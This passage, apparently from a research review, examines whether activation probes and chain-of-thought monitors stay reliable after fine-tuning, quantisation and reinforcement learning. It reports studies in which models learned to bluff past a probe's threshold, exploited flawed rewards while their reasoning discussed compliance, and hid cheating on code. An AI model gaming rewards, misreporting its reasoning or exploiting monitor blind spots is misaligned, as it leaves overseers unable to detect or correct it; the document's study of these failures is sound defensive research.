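Checkpoints must be close enough together for the alarm to come before behaviour changes. If a rule requires two consecutive crossings, the alarm can come up to two checkpoint intervals after the signal first crosses the threshold. With the 40-step lead that Beigi and colleagues measured, checkpoints would have to be less than 20 steps apart to guarantee any warning, and closer still to allow time for the analysis. But halving the interval doubles the number of readings, which doubles the expected number of false alarms from single crossings.

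The onset of hacking also varies between runs that differ only in their random seed. Deng and colleagues split ten runs of each set-up into two groups of five, and the groups' median onsets differed by 23.5 per cent on average. A forecast should therefore give a range of training steps, and a baseline from a single earlier run could be badly wrong.

Even the amount of ordinary variation changes during training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a tiny change to the weights of a 77-million-parameter model, then continued training the changed and unchanged copies on the same data. After 1,000 further steps, copies made at step 2,000 disagreed on the most likely next token about 27 per cent of the time, though their losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Copies made at step 4,000 disagreed only 1 to 1.5 per cent of the time. With two other seeds,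 the sensitive checkpoints they identified came at steps 1,500 and 3,500.

A threshold set during a stable period could therefore give false alarms during a sensitive one, and a threshold set during a sensitive period could miss real changes later. Developers could measure the variation directly by training several slightly altered copies from the same checkpoint, but they would have to repeat this throughout training, which would take more compute.

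## Do monitors built before a shift still work after it?

A linear probe fitted to one checkpoint can fail in three ways as training continues. The direction that represents the property it detects can change, so the probe measures the wrong part of the activations. The threshold can become wrong, so the probe still ranks inputs correctly but flags too many or too few. Or the property can stop influencing the model's behaviour, so the probe still measures it accurately but no longer predicts what the model will do.

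A moved direction lowers the probe's AUC, as in the rotation example earlier, so a test on labelled examples reveals it. A wrong threshold leaves AUC unchanged. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2.33 to allow 1 per cent false alarms. Further training then raises every score by 1, for harmless and harmful inputs alike:

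false alarms = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 1) ≈ 9%

AUC depends only on how the scores rank, and adding 1 to all of them does not change the ranking.

A fall in the scores is more dangerous than a rise because it looks like an improvement. If harmful inputs score 3 on average, with the same spread, the threshold catches 75 per cent of them. If every score then falls by 1, false alarms almost disappear, but the probe catches only 37 per cent of harmful inputs.

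A monitor's AUC and false-alarm rate can stay the same even if the property it detects stops affecting behaviour. In the maze example, a probe might detect which stored route the network has retrieved. If the network switches to search but still retrieves that route, the probe stays accurate, and on the 500 familiar mazes it still predicts where the network will go. Only testing on an altered maze or intervening on the stored route would show that the network no longer uses the route to choose its moves.

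### Frozen probes after quantisation and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes monitored prompts for harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse (as opposed to safe ones that resemble them).

Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways:

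- Five were forms of quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run.
- Three used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. The training data covered general instructions, safety behaviour or the removal of personal information.
- Three repeated the LoRA updates with the added matrices merged into the main weights.
- One used QLoRA, which trains the added matrices on top of a quantised model.

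Each test case combined a model, a monitor, an update, one of six layers and one of five probes, which were each trained on a different subsample of the data. This would have made 2,880 test cases, but three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520.

| Update | Cases | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
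| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The property mattered as much as the update:

| Monitor | Median AUC before the update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
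| Refusal | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

These shares include the quantised cases, where large drops were rare. Among fine-tuned models alone, more than 80 per cent of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to rewrite text containing personal information, which probably contributed. But safety training left the refusal probes comparatively stable, so retraining a behaviour does not always break its monitor.

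The updated models still represented the property being monitored, but along a different direction. In a check on 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations, and these recovered a median of 98 per cent of the AUC that the old probes had lost.

The study provides less evidence than its 2,520 cases suggest, because the fine-tuned cases come from only 14 models. Six of those are merged versions of another six and failed in almost the same places. That leaves eight distinct fine-tuned models, so Duan's confidence intervals, which treat every case as independent, are probably too narrow. A separate check with three training seeds gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring.

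Duan also counted failures by AUC, so the table omits probes that still ranked prompts correctly but needed a new threshold. Most of the probes read only the last token of the prompt. In 12 cases where Duan monitored the model's response instead, AUC fell by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for prompt probes. Shifts may therefore degrade monitors more when they track what the model is doing rather than what the user has asked.

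### Predicting and repairing failures

A developer with hundreds of probes may not have time to retest them all after every update. Duan trained models to predict how far each probe's AUC would fall, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes in the original activations.

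The predictions were useful but far from exact. Duan held out one kind of case at a time and used a rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the losses with the true order. The baseline was the best of several simple averages over known cases.

| Held out from training | Best simple average | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
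| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The gain for an unseen model was smaller than the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. This is unsurprising, since the predictor was trained on only two models, but developers would most want a prediction for a new model. The predictor is best used to decide which probes to test first.

Repair was more successful. Realignment translates the new activations back into the old ones, so that the original probe can read them:

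1. Run the old and new models on the same prompts, which need no labels.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation h′ into an approximation of the old activation h.
3. Apply the frozen probe to Ah′ in place of h′.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. For personal information, AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations correctly.

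The definition of a repair was generous. A case counted if realignment recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70, and an AUC of 0.70 is too low for many safety uses. This matters little for the personal information and harmful request monitors, which recovered nearly fully. The larger limitation is that every repair followed ordinary fine-tuning, and Duan did not investigate whether the models had also changed how they used the monitored properties.

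### Probes that survive a rotation

A probe can still work after a large rotation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat model from the same developer and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

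The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources. A 30° rotation also had little effect in the earlier example. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82 to 86 per cent in the distilled models. The probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, perhaps because some of the rotation was at right angles to the directions they measure.

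These results conflict less with Duan's than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words. Duan used the same collection for the refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four kinds of probe Duan tested.

Tsatsos had more trouble with thresholds than with rotation. He used the default threshold, at which a probe rates a prompt as equally likely to be safe or unsafe. On the base models, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign requests that sound harmful, and this rose to 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. The right threshold also depended on the prompts. On the same model, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in the second collection.

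These probes may still work partly because they respond to the wording of a prompt, which stays the same when the model changes. On the second collection, a classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.64, and the base models' probes reached 0.67 to 0.84. A monitor for something that comes from the model itself, such as an intention to cheat, could not rely on the prompt's wording.

### Frozen probes after reinforcement learning

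Developers most need monitors to keep working during reinforcement learning, but fewer studies have tested frozen probes there. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained to code with GRPO. Their probe decoded arbitrary word pairings given in the prompt. A prompt might pair "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue", add distracting text, and then ask what goes with "lock".

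The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start of training fell from 86.4 to 71.4 per cent, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2 per cent. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, compared with nearly all of it in Duan's fine-tuned models. Some of the information may have become harder for any linear probe to read. The model also got worse at the task, falling from 59 to 51 per cent correct on prompts with ten pairs. These figures come from one training run, and another refitted probe in the same study showed no clear trend.

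*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a 600-million-parameter Qwen model with a public version trained with GRPO. The direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 between the two models. A refitted probe still separated the questions perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that saw only the words reached an AUC of 0.99.

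Reinforcement learning can also leave activations almost unchanged. Tsatsos excluded models trained by reinforcement learning alone because, in the ones he examined, old and new activations for the same prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. In the last layer of Nabi's models, the average similarity was about 0.49. Nabi did not train the second model, so differences other than GRPO may have contributed. A developer cannot tell whether a probe still works just from knowing that the model has gone through reinforcement learning.

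Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide the clearest case of a threshold failing. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model some facts and rules and asked whether a goal followed from them. If the goal did not follow, the honest answer earned a reward r, but only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow. Claiming that the goal followed earned a smaller reward b, even without a valid proof. If p is the chance that the model's list is correct, bluffing pays better on average when:

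p × r < b

No run with p × r above b ended in bluffing. A few runs with p × r slightly below b stayed honest because the model got better at writing the lists. In the runs that ended in bluffing, the model bluffed on at least 80 per cent of the problems where the goal did not follow.

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe to detect whether the goal really followed. In ten collapsed models, its AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores for goals that did not follow had moved past the old threshold, so the probe classified 55 to 98 per cent of them as following, as the model's bluffs did. A developer who looked for bluffs by comparing the model's answers with the probe would probably have missed most of them, even though the activations still encoded whether the goal followed. In the runs that stayed honest, the old threshold was still 91 to 99.6 per cent accurate,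 so a developer who validated it only on honest models would have found nothing wrong.

Frozen probes can also fail when the model is trained against them, but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that new probes fitted after such training could still detect the property.

### Comparing activations with fixed examples

Realignment requires a new map after every update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to avoid this by describing each input through its relation to a few hundred example inputs, called anchors. Their probes read a list of angles in place of the activations themselves:

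r(x) = [angle between h(x) and h(a₁), …, angle between h(x) and h(aₖ)]

Here a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. Suppose an input's activations point at 20° and those of two anchors point at 50° and 110°. The list of angles between the input and the anchors is then 30° and 90°. If training rotates all activations by 40°, the list stays the same if the developer runs the anchors through the new model, but it becomes 10° and 50° if she keeps their old activations.

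To test the method, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest for two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests. They used LoRA and QLoRA with 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of the average losses over these four set-ups, in hundredths of AUC:

| Probe | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one layer | 8.0–9.8 | 4.8–8.1 |
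| Angles, one layer, old anchor activations | 4.0–7.4 | 6.5–13.0 |
| Angles, one layer, new anchor activations | 2.6–7.6 | 3.3–6.7 |
| Angles, six layers together, old anchor activations | 3.3–4.2 | 0.1–1.2 |
| Angles, six layers together, new anchor activations | 3.2–6.5 | 0.2–1.5 |

The best version combined six layers and kept the anchors' old activations, which is surprising because old activations do not cancel a rotation. Running the anchors through the new model often helped the single-layer probes but sometimes made the six-layer probes worse. Bakker and Louizos conclude that cancelling a shared movement of prompts and anchors does not explain the strongest results.

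The comparison also changes two things at once, since the six-layer probes use more layers than each standard probe. In the larger model, single-layer angles with old anchor activations did worse than standard probes in all four set-ups. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers. A standard probe trained on all six layers would be a fairer baseline.

The standard probes in this study lost more performance than Duan's refusal probes, whose median loss was about 0.005, even though both studies used XSTest prompts. The details of the fine-tuning evidently matter too, so a monitor isn't necessarily stable just because a similar one kept working in another study.

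Researchers can also use angles to transfer a probe between models, even ones with different numbers of neurons. On average, the transferred probes kept about 99 per cent of their advantage over guessing when they predicted which answer a model would choose. The figure was 91 per cent for predicting which answer was correct, 88 per cent for whether a mathematical solution would be right, and 85 per cent for unsafe responses. Losses were larger at low false-alarm rates, where real monitors usually operate.

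Transfer sometimes failed completely. A transferred probe for correct mathematics had an AUC of about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. The information was present in the model but the transferred probe did not detect it, so monitors transferred with this method still need to be tested on the new model.

### Does written reasoning stay informative?

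A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, rather than a direction in activation space, fails when the reasoning no longer reflects what the model does. The evidence on whether reinforcement learning causes this mismatch is mixed.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. It introduces 13 evaluations, some of which change the task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI warns that two runs are not much evidence and that training on a much larger scale could still reduce monitorability.

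*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that the early gains depend strongly on the training data. It linked them to the model's outputs becoming more concentrated and its attention shifting towards the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the reasoning. A model's written reasoning can therefore become more useful to a monitor without becoming a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

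Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found much worse results when the reward contradicted the instructions. They trained three open models on three tasks, each in two versions. One version received a reward that matched the instructions. The other received a flawed reward:

- for exceeding a word limit stated in the prompt;
- for preferring Gemini's answers to Claude's when human judges had rated them equal;
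- for code that passed some tests but not all of them.

By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards exploited them in at least 93 per cent of responses on the first two tasks and at least 59 per cent on coding. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of these responses on average. In the first task, models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. The average score was 0.13 on a measure that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, where 1 means perfect detection with no false alarms.

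This gap appeared without any training pressure on the reasoning itself. Golechha and colleagues had seen something similar when a model worked on an honest solution in its reasoning and then submitted a hack. But Yan and Hewitt's rewards were extreme, because a model that followed the instructions perfectly received no reward on two of the three tasks. This may explain why their results differ from those of OpenAI's runs, where flawed rewards were presumably less common. An average over many evaluations could also hide a severe failure on the few tasks whose rewards are flawed.

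Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that does not require knowing the flaw in advance. They showed another language model some responses with their rewards, asked it to describe what the reward favoured, and added this description to the training prompts. The models being trained began to discuss the real reward in their reasoning, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

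Shorter reasoning can be less informative too. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly, then had another model grade how completely and clearly its reasoning supported its answers, on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps. Further training then rewarded reasoning that made the model's own output more predictable:

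reward = log P(output | prompt, this reasoning) − log average P(output | prompt, other sampled reasoning)

In the full version, the average also includes the reasoning being scored, and the reward is divided by output length. On the same questions, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length.

The method also worked on a coding model that hid its cheating. After the training, a monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, with few extra false alarms. The model's rate of cheating also fell, from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent, so the training changed its behaviour as well as how openly it reasoned. The monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheating, so it is not enough by itself.

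A separate study by OpenAI found that current reasoning models struggle to control their written reasoning, even when told that someone is monitoring it, and that further post-training reduces this control. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but the models in Yan and Hewitt's experiments mostly went on discussing the prompt while training changed what they produced, so they did not need to conceal anything deliberately.

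### Has anyone tested a monitor across a known internal shift?

None of these studies tests a frozen monitor across a shift in which one computation is known to have replaced another while behaviour stayed the same. Bottman and Oblomkov come closest, since they controlled the training that moved their models from honesty to bluffing. But the models' behaviour changed too, and the study did not identify the computation that produced the bluffs. Nabi distinguishes whether a probe can still decode a property, whether the property's direction is stable, and whether the same computation produces it, but does not test the last.

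The small network that learned to add modulo 113 would be a good first test. Its answers to the training pairs hardly changed while the wave circuit replaced memorisation, and excluded loss shows when the replacement happened. A researcher could fit a probe at epoch 1,400 to detect, say, whether the answer is greater than 56, then apply it unchanged to every later checkpoint. The network trained without weight decay never made the switch, so it could show how much a probe's accuracy falls through ordinary drift. The comparison would be imperfect because weight decay also changes the activations directly.

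Until someone runs a test of this kind, the fine-tuning results support only limited conclusions. They show that a monitor can fail while the information it needs is still present, and that a monitor with a good AUC can have a bad threshold. How often monitors would fail if a model began to plan or to reason about consequences is still unknown, because most of the updates were small and used supervised examples, and most of the probes detected facts about the prompt. A request for a weapon is harmful whether the model responds out of habit or after weighing the outcomes, so a probe for harmful requests could work perfectly before and after such a shift.

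A failing probe is also ambiguous evidence, because the failure may reflect only a rotation of the model's representations. Developers therefore should not use whether their existing monitors still work as a test for internal shifts.

### When to test a monitor again

Developers should retest a monitor after any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning before relying on it again. Duan's results suggest that quantisation alone needs only a quick check. During a long training run, developers should test at regular intervals and compare each checkpoint with the one on which they built the monitor. They should also retest whenever a progress measure or another internal signal triggers an alarm, even if the model's behaviour looks normal.

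The choice of data depends on the failure that the test should detect:

- The original held-out examples show whether the change in the model has affected the monitor, because the inputs stay the same.
- Recent harmless inputs show whether the threshold still gives the intended false-alarm rate. They should include benign requests that sound dangerous, where Tsatsos's probes did worst.
- Fresh outputs from the new model are necessary if the monitor reads responses or predicts the model's own actions. The old labels may no longer be correct, because the new model may act differently.
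- Altered tasks, like the mazes with an added wall, can show whether the monitored property still predicts behaviour when the old and new methods would give different answers.

Checking a threshold can take more data than checking AUC. On 300 harmless inputs, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent raises three alarms on average, and one with a rate of 9 per cent raises 27, so the failure in the worked example would be obvious. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent would add only three alarms on average, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 inputs, the averages would be 20 and 40, which are much easier to tell apart.

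The test results then suggest what to do:

| Result at the new checkpoint | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AUC is unchanged but the false-alarm or detection rate has moved | wrong threshold | reset the threshold on current data |
| The frozen probe is worse but a refitted probe works | moved direction | realign the activations or keep the refitted probe |
| A refitted probe also fails | information lost, moved to another layer or no longer linear | search other layers and build a new monitor |
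| The probe works, but changing the property inside the model no longer changes behaviour as it did | the property no longer drives behaviour | find out what drives it now |

The last row requires an intervention at both checkpoints, such as deleting or strengthening the probe's direction, with random directions as a control. If the intervention had no effect at the old checkpoint, its lack of effect at the new one isn't evidence of a change. Developers should therefore record the intervention's effect when they first build the monitor.

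Realignment is not enough in the last two cases, and it can also hide a shift. If the maze network has switched from stored routes to search, a map fitted on the 500 familiar mazes could learn to turn the network's new activations back into the old stored routes, because both methods produce the same paths on those mazes. The repaired probe would look as good as the original there. To expose the problem, the developer would have to test the probe on a maze that was left out of the fitting and altered so that the stored route no longer works.

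The equivalent test for written reasoning uses tasks where a program can detect the misbehaviour independently, so developers can count the cases the monitor misses. OpenAI has released data and code for many of its monitorability evaluations and reports results for models from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, so others can compare successive models on the same tasks. Yan and Hewitt's results suggest adding tasks that resemble the weakest rewards in the training run, because a monitor that works well on other tasks may miss nearly all the misbehaviour on these.
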